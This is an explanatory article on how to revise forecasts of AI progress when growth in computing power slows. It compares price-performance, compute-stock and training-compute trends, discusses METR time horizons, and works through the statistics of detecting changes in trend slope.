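# Slowing growth in computing power and forecasts of AI progress: how to revise a trend when its growth rate changes

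## What it means for computing growth to slow

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often start from a trend in computing power, or compute. The term can mean the amount of arithmetic that chips can do in a given time, or the total they did to train a model. For over a decade, developers have trained their leading models with several times more compute each year, and models trained with more compute have performed better in a fairly regular way. A forecaster who expects this growth to continue can extend the trend to estimate when a given amount of compute, and perhaps some level of ability, will arrive. If growth slows, that date moves later, and the forecaster has to work out by how much. Second-derivative reasoning means forecasting from how a growth rate is changing as well as from the rate itself.

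Suppose that at the end of 2023 a forecaster plotted the total computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter on a logarithmic scale, where growth by the same factor every year makes a straight line. The forecaster then drew a line through the 2023 points and extended it. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, reported that this new capacity had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. The later points therefore fall far below the line, although the capacity sold has more than doubled every year. Part of the gap may come from the choice of 2023 as the starting point, since Epoch AI describes that year as a surge that followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Even people who accept these figures can draw different conclusions from them, depending on what they mean by "slowed" and which kind of computing power they are considering.

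### Level, growth rate and change in growth rate

The level of a quantity is how much of it there is at a given date. Its growth rate is its proportional increase per year, which equals the slope of its trend on a logarithmic scale. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) defines the growth rate of a quantity y as d(log y)/dt. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) starts its test for exponential growth from the equation log y = α + βt plus random noise, where β is the constant growth rate. In a slowdown, the growth rate falls while the quantity keeps rising. As long as the rate is falling, the second derivative of log y is negative, and the trend line on a logarithmic scale bends towards the horizontal.

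Take a quantity that starts at 1, doubles every year for four years and then doubles only every two years. (Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, made just this change in 1975 to his forecast of how many transistors would fit on a given area of chip.)

| Year | Level | Added during the year | Yearly factor | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
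| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 22.6 | 6.6 | 1.41 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 32 | 9.4 | 1.41 | 5 |
| 7 | 45.3 | 13.3 | 1.41 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 18.7 | 1.41 | 6 |

The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the level. It rises by 1 a year at first and then by 0.5, so the growth rate has halved. The yearly additions dip only in year 5, and by year 6 they are larger than in any earlier year. Someone who looked only at the additions would see a brief dip in an otherwise rising series, while a chart of the logarithm would show a permanently lower slope.

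The yearly addition dips only because this slowdown is so abrupt. If a quantity doubles in one year, the next year's addition will be larger as long as the quantity grows by a factor of more than 1.5, so additions keep rising through a gentler slowdown. For example, OpenAI had 0.6 gigawatts of data-centre power at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) takes 12 gigawatts as a plausible reading of the company's internal forecast for the end of 2027. Reaching 12 would take growth of about 2.5× a year, down from about 3× in 2025. At that steady pace, OpenAI would still add about 2.9 gigawatts in 2026 and 7.2 in 2027, up from 1.3 in 2025.

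Points can fall below an old trend line even if the growth rate hasn't changed. A factory fire or a late chip generation can lower the level once and leave the growth rate as it was. The new points then run parallel to the old line, and every future milestone arrives late by the same amount. If the growth rate falls, the delay keeps growing. The series in the table reaches 64 in year 8, two years behind its old schedule, and 256 in year 12, four years behind.

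### Doubling times and yearly factors

Some sources state growth as a doubling time and others as a yearly factor. The conversion is

yearly factor = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months).

A doubling time of 9 months means growth of 2^(12/9), or about 2.5×, a year. Doubling every six months means growth of 4× a year, and doubling every two years means 1.41×, an increase of 41%. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so growth of 6× a year means doubling every 4.6 months.

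Yearly growth factors make the size of a slowdown hard to judge by eye. A drop from 4× to 2× a year halves the growth rate, because the doubling time goes from six months to twelve. The drop from 6× to 2.5× in the opening example is also almost exactly a halving, although it looks much larger. Comparisons of growth rates should therefore use logarithms or doubling times, not the ratio of the yearly factors.

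### Which computing power

Transistor density, the number of transistors on a given area of chip, is the quantity in Moore's law. It matters to AI mainly through price-performance, which is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, after inflation. The two can part company. Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, a magazine article from the time when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, reports that density on the best chips was still rising exponentially although the cost of a transistor had stopped falling in 2011. On one measure Moore's law was alive and on the other it had been dead for a decade. (Price-performance can still improve when transistors get no cheaper, if designers make better use of them.)

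Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The compute stock is all the computing capacity that a company or the world has installed at a given time. A developer can train a much larger model on an unchanged stock by running more of its chips for longer, and one company's stock can grow faster than the world's for some years if its share rises. Estimates of the stock's growth also depend on the period and on whose chips are counted. Epoch AI estimates growth of 3.3× a year since 2022 for all the major chip designers together and 2.3× a year since 2019 for Nvidia's chips alone.

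Growth in the stock of computing power is also easy to confuse with growth in the yearly additions to it. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock tripled in 2025 and that installations that year were 2.7 times those of the year before. If installations kept growing at exactly 2.7× a year and nobody retired a chip, the stock would grow 2.8× in the next year and 2.74× in the year after, approaching 2.7×. The stock's growth would slow even though the growth rate of installations had not changed. If installations instead stayed at their 2025 amount, the stock would still rise by 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third. Flat spending would increase the stock somewhat faster than that, since each year's money buys better chips.

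### Spending and price-performance

For any single training run,

training compute = spending on the run × operations per dollar.

Operations per dollar depend on the hardware's price-performance, the number of years over which its cost is spread, and the fraction of time the chips do useful work. If the last two stay constant, operations per dollar grow at the same rate as price-performance. Training compute is spending multiplied by operations per dollar, so its yearly growth factor is the product of their yearly growth factors. Its logarithmic growth rate is therefore the growth rate of spending plus the growth rate of operations per dollar, both also measured in logarithms.

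Growth in training compute can therefore speed up while growth in price-performance slows. In *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, Grace (2017) examined graphics chips and a collection of benchmark records. She found that computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years, but that the same drop now seemed to take roughly twelve years. Her conclusion was tentative because her sources conflicted. The example below combines her two rates with invented rates for spending.

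| Period | Operations per dollar, yearly factor | Spending on the run, yearly factor | Training compute, yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1.78 (tenfold in 4 years) | 1.5 | 2.67 |
| Later | 1.21 (tenfold in 12 years) | 3 | 3.63 |

In the table, the growth rate of price-performance falls by two-thirds, yet training compute grows faster than before. Something similar has happened in AI, where Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4× a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending. A forecaster who had taken Grace's finding as a sign that AI training was about to slow would have overlooked spending, the larger source of growth. However, the acceleration in the table lasts only as long as spending keeps tripling each year. If spending went back to growing by half each year, training compute would grow 1.82× a year, well below the rate in the earlier period.

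The identity is exact for one run, but published growth rates rarely satisfy it. Epoch AI estimates that spending on large training runs grows 2.4× a year and that the computing power a dollar of AI chips buys grows about 30% a year. Multiplying these gives growth in training compute of about 3.1× a year, less than the 4.4× that Epoch AI measures directly. The estimates cover different models and years, so the gap doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, but it is a reason not to calculate one rate from the other two.

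Training compute is also the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the run, adjusted for idle time. Epoch AI estimates that, from 2018 on, the number of chips grew 1.69× a year, their speed 1.41× and the length of runs 1.53×. On a logarithmic scale, longer runs account for about a third of the total growth. Runs cannot keep lengthening at this rate for long, because they already took months when Asterisk discussed them and few firms would wait years for a model. Growth in training compute could therefore slow because developers reach the longest run they will tolerate, even if the chip industry keeps growing as fast as before.

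### From computing power to AI progress

Forecasters care about compute because it affects what models can do. Capabilities also depend on algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets the same training compute yield a better model. Epoch AI estimates that better training techniques and data reduce the compute needed for a model of given quality about threefold each year; Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5×. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so the logarithmic growth rates again add. If training compute grows 4× a year and methods improve 3×, effective compute grows 12×. If growth in training compute drops to 2×, effective compute still grows 6× a year. Its logarithmic growth rate falls by 28%, while that of training compute falls by half. This assumes that methods keep improving at the same pace. Whitfill and colleagues doubt that, because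 researchers need compute to run the experiments that produce better methods. In their model, the growth rate of effective compute also falls by half.

Many forecasters measure ability itself with the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model relating its chance of success to the time the task took a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's fitted chance of success is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, or grown about 3.4×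 a year.

Individual time-horizon estimates are rough. METR (2026) gives error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, wider for the newest models, and horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when the work involves using a computer by sight. The slope is more reliable than the levels, as Kwa and colleagues point out, because an easy batch of tasks raises the estimate for every model at once. On its page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A levelling-off in that range could therefore come from the test rather than the models.

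Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that models remain comparable after any one test becomes too easy. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, but a change in points gained per year does indicate faster or slower progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. The ECI therefore behaves like a logarithmic quantity, and a forecaster should plot it on a linear axis. Epoch AI's *Methodology* derives the index from benchmark scores alone, with no assumptions about compute or release dates, so comparing the index with compute is not circular.

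Compute became important in AI forecasting because of a regularity that OpenAI published in 2020. Language models learn by predicting text, and their loss measures how far off the predictions are. Loss followed a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in compute lowered it by the same percentage, about 11% in Asterisk's summary of the result. Steady exponential growth in compute therefore brings a steady percentage fall in loss each year, and slower growth brings a smaller one. It is much harder to say how much useful ability a model gains from an 11% lower loss. The time horizon offers a more tangible link. Whitfill and colleagues plotted OpenAI's research compute and the time horizons of its models from 2018 to 2025 and got two nearly straight lines of nearly the same slope. But any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years can be made to line up like that, so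 the match alone doesn't show how much time horizon growth would slow if compute growth did.

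## Whether computing growth has slowed, and by which measure

Price-performance has the longest record of these measures, going back to the 1940s, but estimates of how long a tenfold gain takes at the 2010s rate range from four to seventeen years, mostly because they differ in what they count as an operation and whose prices they use. Any slowdown has to be measured against the earlier rate, which is also somewhat uncertain. Training compute and the compute stock have much shorter records, consisting largely of outsiders' estimates.

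### The earlier rate

*Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), from AI Impacts, the research group for which Grace wrote her 2017 summary, compares several histories of computing prices. It reports that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the preceding quarter century, or 1.78× a year. The economist William Nordhaus found much slower growth in the 1960s and 1970s, under 30% a year, and then about 80% a year from 1980 to 2001. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, using a different data set, also found slow growth in the 1970s and 1980s followed by an acceleration. So the record already contains one slowdown that reversed, and the four-year figure describes an unusually fast period. AI Impacts estimated that floating-point operations per dollar had grown tenfold every 7.7 years since the 1940s.

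A chip trend with a tenfold gain every eight years is therefore growing at half the old rate on one baseline and at almost exactly the old rate on the other. The faster baseline relies partly on a Wikipedia table that AI Impacts called dubious, because its newest price was less than a tenth of any that the group could find elsewhere. The other sources gave similar rates, but two of them used much the same data.

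### What counts as an operation

Grace's finding of a slowdown is based on AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017). The group collected launch prices and theoretical peak speeds for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that now does most AI computing, and archived lists of prices and test scores from Passmark, a benchmarking site. The GPU data implied that the price of computing fell tenfold every 10 to 16 years, and the Passmark data implied a tenfold fall every 12 years. Neither dataset showed any slowing between 2011 and 2017. The slowdown appears only when these data are compared with the older series, which used different machines and tests, and AI Impacts accepted that this might explain some of the gap. The group also warned that it had tended to look for mistakes when a result seemed unbelievable, so any remaining errors probably favour believable results.

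These rates are for operations on 32-bit numbers. Chips can also work with 64-bit numbers, which are more precise, or with 16-bit numbers, which need less circuitry and are precise enough for much AI work. In the same data, 64-bit performance per dollar did not improve for five years and then fell. Anyone who followed only that series would have concluded that GPU progress had stopped. AI Impacts guessed that designers were trading 64-bit speed for 32-bit speed, and disregarded the series.

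The choice of format mattered just as much in AI Impacts' next study, *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020). Prices fell tenfold in about 17 years for 32-bit operations, 10 years for 16-bit operations and 5 years for 16-bit fused multiply-adds. A fused multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step, and it is the only kind of arithmetic done by Nvidia's tensor cores, which are circuits built for AI. AI Impacts thought the faster rates might partly be a catching-up effect, as designers gave more of each chip to 16-bit work. That kind of gain ends when there is no more of the chip to reassign.

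Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found a smaller difference between formats. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (1.33× a year) for 32-bit operations and every 2.3 years for 16-bit ones. Epoch AI suspected that AI Impacts had got its fast 16-bit result by following only the cheapest chip at each date, which left nine data points. However, Epoch AI's 16-bit estimate comes from 91 chips, and its 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 3.6 years is too wide to rule out a large difference.

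Whether those 470 GPUs show a slowdown depends on whether the fitted trend allows the growth rate to change. Epoch AI fitted a single rate to the whole period. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) let the rate change in 2015 and found that the same chips improved by 1.39× a year before that date and 1.21× after, a statistically significant drop. They chose 2015 mainly to space their periods evenly, so the true turning point, if there was one, could lie elsewhere. They also counted 32-bit operations, because Epoch AI had found similar trends across number formats. Nvidia added 16-bit circuits to its GPUs in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, so some of the apparent slowdown may come from the same shift in chip design that had already distorted the 64-bit series.

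The opposite choice is to count whatever arithmetic a chip does best. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied 102 data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025, using tensor-core speeds where a chip had them. They found that 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years and launch prices every 5.03 years. These figures imply that performance per dollar grew about 1.41× a year, before adjusting for inflation. They object to studies that keep tensor operations separate, including one based on Epoch AI's data, because these miss much of the progress. They also object to Huang's law, the claim by Nvidia's chief executive that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years. Nvidia's figures for it move from 16-bit to 4-bit operations over the period, which nearly doubles the growth rate.

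The 1.41× annual growth rate also includes a gain that can't be repeated. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit circuits and tensor cores together raised performance by roughly a factor of ten. Without that factor, growth over the 18 years averages about 1.25× a year. Epoch AI similarly found that the raw number of operations per second grew only about 20% a year, with tensor cores and shorter number formats supplying further gains. AI chips have therefore kept improving at a good pace partly through specialisation, and a forecaster who extends the full rate assumes that designers will find more gains of that kind.

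### Whose price, and which chip

AI Impacts compared GPU launch prices with the prices shops and resellers later charged. The price of 32-bit computing performance took 12.5 years to fall tenfold at launch prices and 17 years at selling prices. Different starting dates explained only a small part of the gap. AI Impacts preferred selling prices because buyers can also choose older chips that have become cheaper. But selling prices move for reasons unrelated to technology. They rose in 2017, which AI Impacts attributed to demand from cryptocurrency miners, although excluding data from 2017 onward barely changed the 32-bit trend.

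Rental prices have the same problem. The hourly price of an Amazon server fell by nearly half on the same terms, from $1.17 in April 2015 to $0.62 in October 2017. Coyle and Hampton found that UK cloud prices fell fastest around the end of 2013, when a new competitor entered the market. Such a drop can come from shrinking profit margins, and prices fall more slowly once margins are thin.

The measured growth rate also depends on which chips are counted. In Epoch AI's data, performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for the GPUs that machine-learning researchers used and every 2.95 years for the best-value GPU of each month. Epoch AI attributed part of the faster rate to researchers switching to better chips.

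For its latest estimate, Epoch AI weighted each chip by how much buyers spent on it. It multiplied operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as a gain. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes just under six years, which is slower than the four-year baseline and faster than the 7.7-year one. The 49% rate also exceeds the 30% a year that Epoch AI had earlier estimated for leading AI chips. Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 from 2016, or roughly 1.5× a year, so growth was almost the same over this longer period.

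Three years is a short period, though, and most of the growth came in the second half. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A calculation made in mid-2024 would have shown almost no growth, partly because buyers were by then spending nearly $3 billion a quarter on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. In Epoch AI's quarterly figures, average performance per dollar rose about 6% between the start of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, or 15% without the H20.

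Google's TPU v6e has had the best performance per dollar on Epoch AI's list since the third quarter of 2024, and that figure has hardly changed. Over the next five quarters, the average for all chips sold more than doubled. The ranking favors Google, because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay. Even so, a series that tracked only the best-value chip would show a stall while the average was improving fastest.

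### Slowdowns in official statistics

Economists have a similar argument about official price indexes. Statistical agencies try to track the price of a product while holding its quality constant, which is difficult when every new chip is better than the last. Coyle and Hampton matched the scores of central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers, to their prices. They then compared the resulting cost of computing with an official US index for semiconductor parts.

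| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of CPU computing | Yearly fall in the official index |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 36% | 6% |
| 2005–2015 | 19% | 5% |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 3% |

The official index shows a mild slowdown, while the processor data show progress almost stopping. But the official category covers miscellaneous devices and parts, including wafers and heat sinks, so it matches processors only loosely. The 3% in the middle column is an average over four tests with different results. Costs fell about 10% a year after 2015 on the two tests that measure how much work a system gets through, but rose on one that measures how quickly it finishes a single task.

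Official figures can also exaggerate a slowdown. Coyle and Hampton describe a 2023 study in which David Byrne and colleagues measured the chip industry's output by counting transistors. Their index had a smaller boom in the 1990s and a smaller slowdown from the late 2000s than the official data. If the transistor count is the better measure, part of the official slowdown came from the way agencies adjust prices for quality. But a transistor count doesn't measure how well designers use the transistors.

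Progress in CPUs has slowed, but this matters much less for AI than it would have in 2005. Coyle and Hampton's estimate of price-performance for CPUs and GPUs combined depends on how quickly they assume users switched from CPUs to GPUs. If GPUs made up 5% of computing by 2022, price-performance grew 1.04× a year after 2015, but if they made up 50%, it grew 1.21× a year, almost as fast as the 1.23× of the decade before.

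### The claim that growth is speeding up

Some people think all these trends understate growth because they cover too few years. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds a 2023 consumer graphics card to a chart of computing per dollar since 1900 that the futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised. It then fits a curve whose doubling time keeps getting shorter. On this view, each technology speeds up and then levels off, and another takes over before progress stalls. A trend fitted to GPUs alone would then include the levelling-off but miss the successor. The curve's doubling time in 2023 was 0.93 years, and extending it gave a gain of about 1000-fold by 2030, compared with about 10-fold for a plain exponential.

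The forecast depends most on the successor technology, and the author did not claim to know what it would be. The curve is also less certain than a 123-year record suggests, because the author fitted it by eye and a small change in its shape makes a large difference after seven years. One reader, a former chip designer, pointed out that growth had slowed, with the last three 100-fold gains taking 6, 9 and 11 years. Others raised the physical limits on shrinking transistors. The author replied that prices can fall through cheaper manufacturing even if chips improve slowly, and another reader noted that Nvidia was reportedly keeping 80% to 90% of the sale price of its chips as profit. Competition could lower those prices a lot, but only once. The graphics card on the chart, however, came from AMD, which made almost no operating profit that year.

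A 1000-fold gain in performance per dollar over seven years requires growth of about 2.7× a year. The 1.49× a year that Epoch AI measured from 2023 to 2025 would bring about a 16-fold gain in that time. To reach 1000-fold by 2030, performance per dollar would now have to more than triple every year. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI tracks data-centre chips and the essay tracks the best consumer value, but the data so far fit the plain exponential better.

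### New capacity and the compute stock

Growth in newly sold AI capacity fell from about 6× a year in 2023 to 2.5× since 2024, the clearest slowdown in any of these series. Epoch AI's quarterly chip data show how much of the drop comes from spending. The table uses spending in constant dollars and covers only chips with a known price.

| Period | New capacity | Spending | Performance per dollar |
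|---|---|---|---|
| First to last quarter of 2023 | 4.0× | 4.1× | 0.98× |
| Last quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2024 | 3.6× | 2.5× | 1.4× |
| Last quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | 2.8× | 1.6× | 1.8× |

The first row covers nine months, so its 4.0× is equivalent to a little over 6× a year. Growth in spending then fell steeply, but faster improvement in performance per dollar partly offset the fall. The 2025 gain in performance per dollar came largely from the switch to Blackwell. If it had matched the three-year average of 1.49×, new capacity would have grown only 2.3× on the same spending.

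It is unclear whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but the change was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its next chips, called Rubin, but had not recorded any sales of them by the end of July 2026. Growth can also vary widely from quarter to quarter. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of its chip research, includes an estimate that Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips.

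Growth in the total stock has slowed less than growth in the additions to it. The stock tripled in 2025, compared with average growth of 3.3× a year since 2022. Epoch AI's sales estimates begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers. Adding companies partway through raises the total, which could make growth in the early years look faster than it was. Epoch AI argues that the missing sales matter little to the size of the stock, because the last two years of sales make up most of it. The data also count all chips sold, though some are not yet in a data centre and some older ones will have gone out of use.

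Counting operations leaves out other limits on a chip, especially how fast it can move data in and out of memory. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that, allowing for memory and communication between chips, the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, compared with 2.6× for 8-bit operations. Over a longer period, memory has lagged. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar for Nvidia's best data-centre chips grew less than 6% a year from 2007 to 2025.

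### Training compute

Public figures show no slowdown in the growth of compute used for the largest training runs. In the June 2024 edition of *Machine Learning Trends*, Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew 4× to 5× a year from 2010 to May 2024. It later estimated that training compute for leading language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. The two estimates overlap, so they don't show an acceleration either.

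But we can learn little from these figures about the most recent runs. In a summary with data up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI gives the largest known run as xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so if growth continued at 5× a year, somebody should have completed a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. Outsiders would find it hard to tell if nobody had, because leading developers seldom publish their training compute. A single model can also be misleading. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year, although OpenAI has published a figure for neither. A chart of OpenAI's newest models would therefore show a fall in 2025, even though the largest known run by any company set a new record that year.

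Data centres are harder to hide than training runs. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year. That is faster than the 2.5× a year it found for leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, though the two data sets differ. Company spending on compute has grown at similar rates, about 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list from November 2026. Neither series suggests a recent slowdown, but neither measures training directly, since companies also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments. If the largest site grows 3.3× a year, training runs can grow 5× a year only if they also get longer, use a larger share of the chips or spread over several sites.

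The rates below are yearly growth factors.

| Measure | Period | Earlier rate | Later rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU performance per dollar | 2000–2022 | 1.57× to 2005 | 1.23× to 2015, then 1.03× | Slowed sharply, but AI now depends mainly on other chips |
| GPU performance per dollar, 32-bit, selling prices | 2011–2020, against the 25 years to 2015 | 1.78× | 1.15× | Slower, but the earlier series used other machines and tests |
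| GPU performance per dollar, 32-bit, 470 chips | 2006–2021 | 1.39× to 2015 | 1.21× | Slowed, perhaps partly because designers favoured 16-bit work |
| Nvidia data-centre chips, 16-bit, launch prices before inflation | 2007–2025 | 1.41× throughout | 1.41× throughout | A single fitted rate, so no test of a slowdown; includes a large non-repeatable gain |
| AI chips weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.06× to mid-2024 | About 2× | Faster, but the period covers only one change of generation |
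| AI capacity sold each quarter | 2023–2026 | About 6× in 2023 | About 2.5× since 2024 | Slowed; any further slowing is unproven |
| World stock of AI compute | 2022–2025 | 3.3× on average since 2022 | 3× in 2025 | Slightly slower at most |
| Largest training runs | 2010–2025 | 4–5× to May 2024 | About 5× since 2020 | No slowdown visible; the newest runs are mostly undisclosed |

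## Testing whether a trend has changed its slope

Most comparisons in the previous section are between the average growth rates of two periods. These averages almost always differ, because measurements scatter around any trend, so a forecaster has to judge whether the difference is larger than scatter alone would produce. That judgment can move a forecast by years. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum essay, projects when METR's time horizon will reach a month of human work, or 167 hours. Models reach that length at the end of 2029 if the horizon keeps doubling every seven months, as it has on average since 2019, but at the end of 2027 if it doubles every four months, as it has since 2024.

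### The candidate curves

The usual tests plot the logarithm of the quantity against time and ask which curve describes the points best.

| Curve | What happens to the growth rate | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Stays constant | 2 |
| Quadratic | Changes by the same amount every year | 3 |
| Line with one break | Switches from one constant rate to another | 4, or 5 if the level also jumps |
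| Logistic sigmoid | Falls towards zero as the level nears a ceiling | 3 |

The quadratic model is y = a + bt + ct², where y is the logarithm and t is time. The growth rate at time t is b + 2ct, so growth is slowing if c is negative and accelerating if c is positive.

People usually describe a sigmoid by its inflection point, the date when its yearly increases stop getting larger. On a logistic curve, the growth rate equals its starting value multiplied by (1 − level ÷ ceiling), so it falls from the beginning, although too little to notice at first. At the inflection point, the level is half the ceiling and the growth rate is half its starting value. Dating the inflection of a logistic curve to last year therefore implies that the growth rate had halved by then.

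A more flexible curve will always fit past data at least as well as a simpler curve that is a special case of it, so a good fit proves little. A fairer method is to fit each curve to the points before some date, predict the points after it, and record the errors, then move the date forward and repeat. A curve that has been fitted too closely to random scatter tends to predict badly. However, this method needs data from after the change, so it will miss a slowdown that began only recently.

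### Choosing the break date

Suppose a quantity follows a straight line, with ten yearly points scattered around it. A forecaster who picks a break date before seeing the data and tests for a change of slope at the 5% significance level will find a false break 5% of the time. If the forecaster instead looks at the chart, tries seven dates and reports the best one, the chance of a false break rises. It would be 30% if the seven tests were independent. The actual chance is lower because tests at neighbouring dates use the same points, but it is still well above 5%. Choosing the start of the series after seeing the data also raises the chance of a false break.

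One remedy is to simulate many straight trends with the same amount of scatter, search each for its best break, and count how many of those breaks look as strong as the observed one. Another is to wait for new data. When Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in March 2025, they noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay about METR's 2026 update, points out that the suggestion relied on only six data points. Models released afterwards also fell on the faster trend. They are much better evidence than the original six because Kwa and colleagues had suggested the 2024 break before those results existed.

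### Why curvature is hard to estimate

Take ten yearly points whose logarithms scatter independently around a trend with standard deviation s. Let u be the time in years from the middle of the record, so that u runs from −4.5 to 4.5. The squares of these values add up to 82.5, and the standard error of the slope is

s ÷ √82.5 ≈ 0.110s per year.

For the quadratic term, the useful information lies in the part of u² that a straight line cannot imitate, which is u² − 8.25. The squares of those values add up to 528, so the standard error of c is

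s ÷ √528 ≈ 0.0435s.

The error in the quadratic term is the smaller of the two, but it adds far more error to a forecast because its effect grows with the square of the distance. Ten years past the last point, u is 14.5. The error in the slope then contributes 14.5 × 0.110s, or about 1.6s, and the error in the quadratic term contributes (14.5² − 8.25) × 0.0435s, or about 8.8s. Including the remaining uncertainty in each fit changes the totals only slightly, to 1.63s for the linear fit and 8.94s for the quadratic fit.

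If the points typically scatter by half a doubling, or a factor of about 1.4, the straight-line forecast is typically off by a factor of about 1.8 and the quadratic forecast by a factor of about 22. But the 1.8 figure assumes that the growth rate is constant. When it isn't, the straight-line forecast misses by more than its error bar, which is calculated on the same assumption.

The same calculation shows that a large slowdown can go unnoticed. Suppose growth falls steadily over the ten points from 1.4 doublings a year to 0.6, with the same scatter. The growth rate has dropped by more than half, yet the estimate of c has only about an even chance of lying two standard errors from zero. Twenty years of annual data would cut the error in the slope almost threefold and the error in the quadratic term almost sixfold. Taking more measurements within the same ten years helps much less. Four times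 as many points would halve both errors, and only if the scatter in each new point were independent.

The first and last data points have the most influence on a trend's estimated curvature. In AI, the last point is usually the least certain, because the newest models are close to the limit of what the tests can measure. Ten or so points are therefore rarely enough to estimate how the growth rate is changing, so forecasters often need a default assumption about how growth rates change.

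### A sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons

A 2026 dispute over METR's time horizon involved many of these problems. METR had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and reported that a sigmoid would put the inflection point far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's estimates for 15 models, each among the best when it came out, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their sigmoid had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, already in the past.

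The difference comes largely from the loss, the measure of error that a fit minimises. METR minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes. METR's estimate for GPT-4 at the time was 5.4 minutes, so putting GPT-4 at zero adds no more to Ge and colleagues' loss than missing GPT-5's 138 minutes by 5.4 minutes, or 4%. The last few models therefore determine the shape of the curve, and the six years of earlier growth have little effect on it.

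Ge and colleagues also built a model with two parts. They suspected that the basic abilities of language models had levelled off, and that growth had continued because developers began training models to reason through a problem before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. In their model,

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants and the reasoning part is zero for models without this training. A link function connects each part to the model's release date. They tried sigmoids, exponentials and splines (flexible curves made from joined polynomials), and fitted all three to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks. They then compared the resulting horizons with METR's estimates.

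| Curve | Mean squared error, in square minutes |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Two parts, sigmoid links | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two parts, spline links | 512 |
| Two parts, exponential links | 2,875 |

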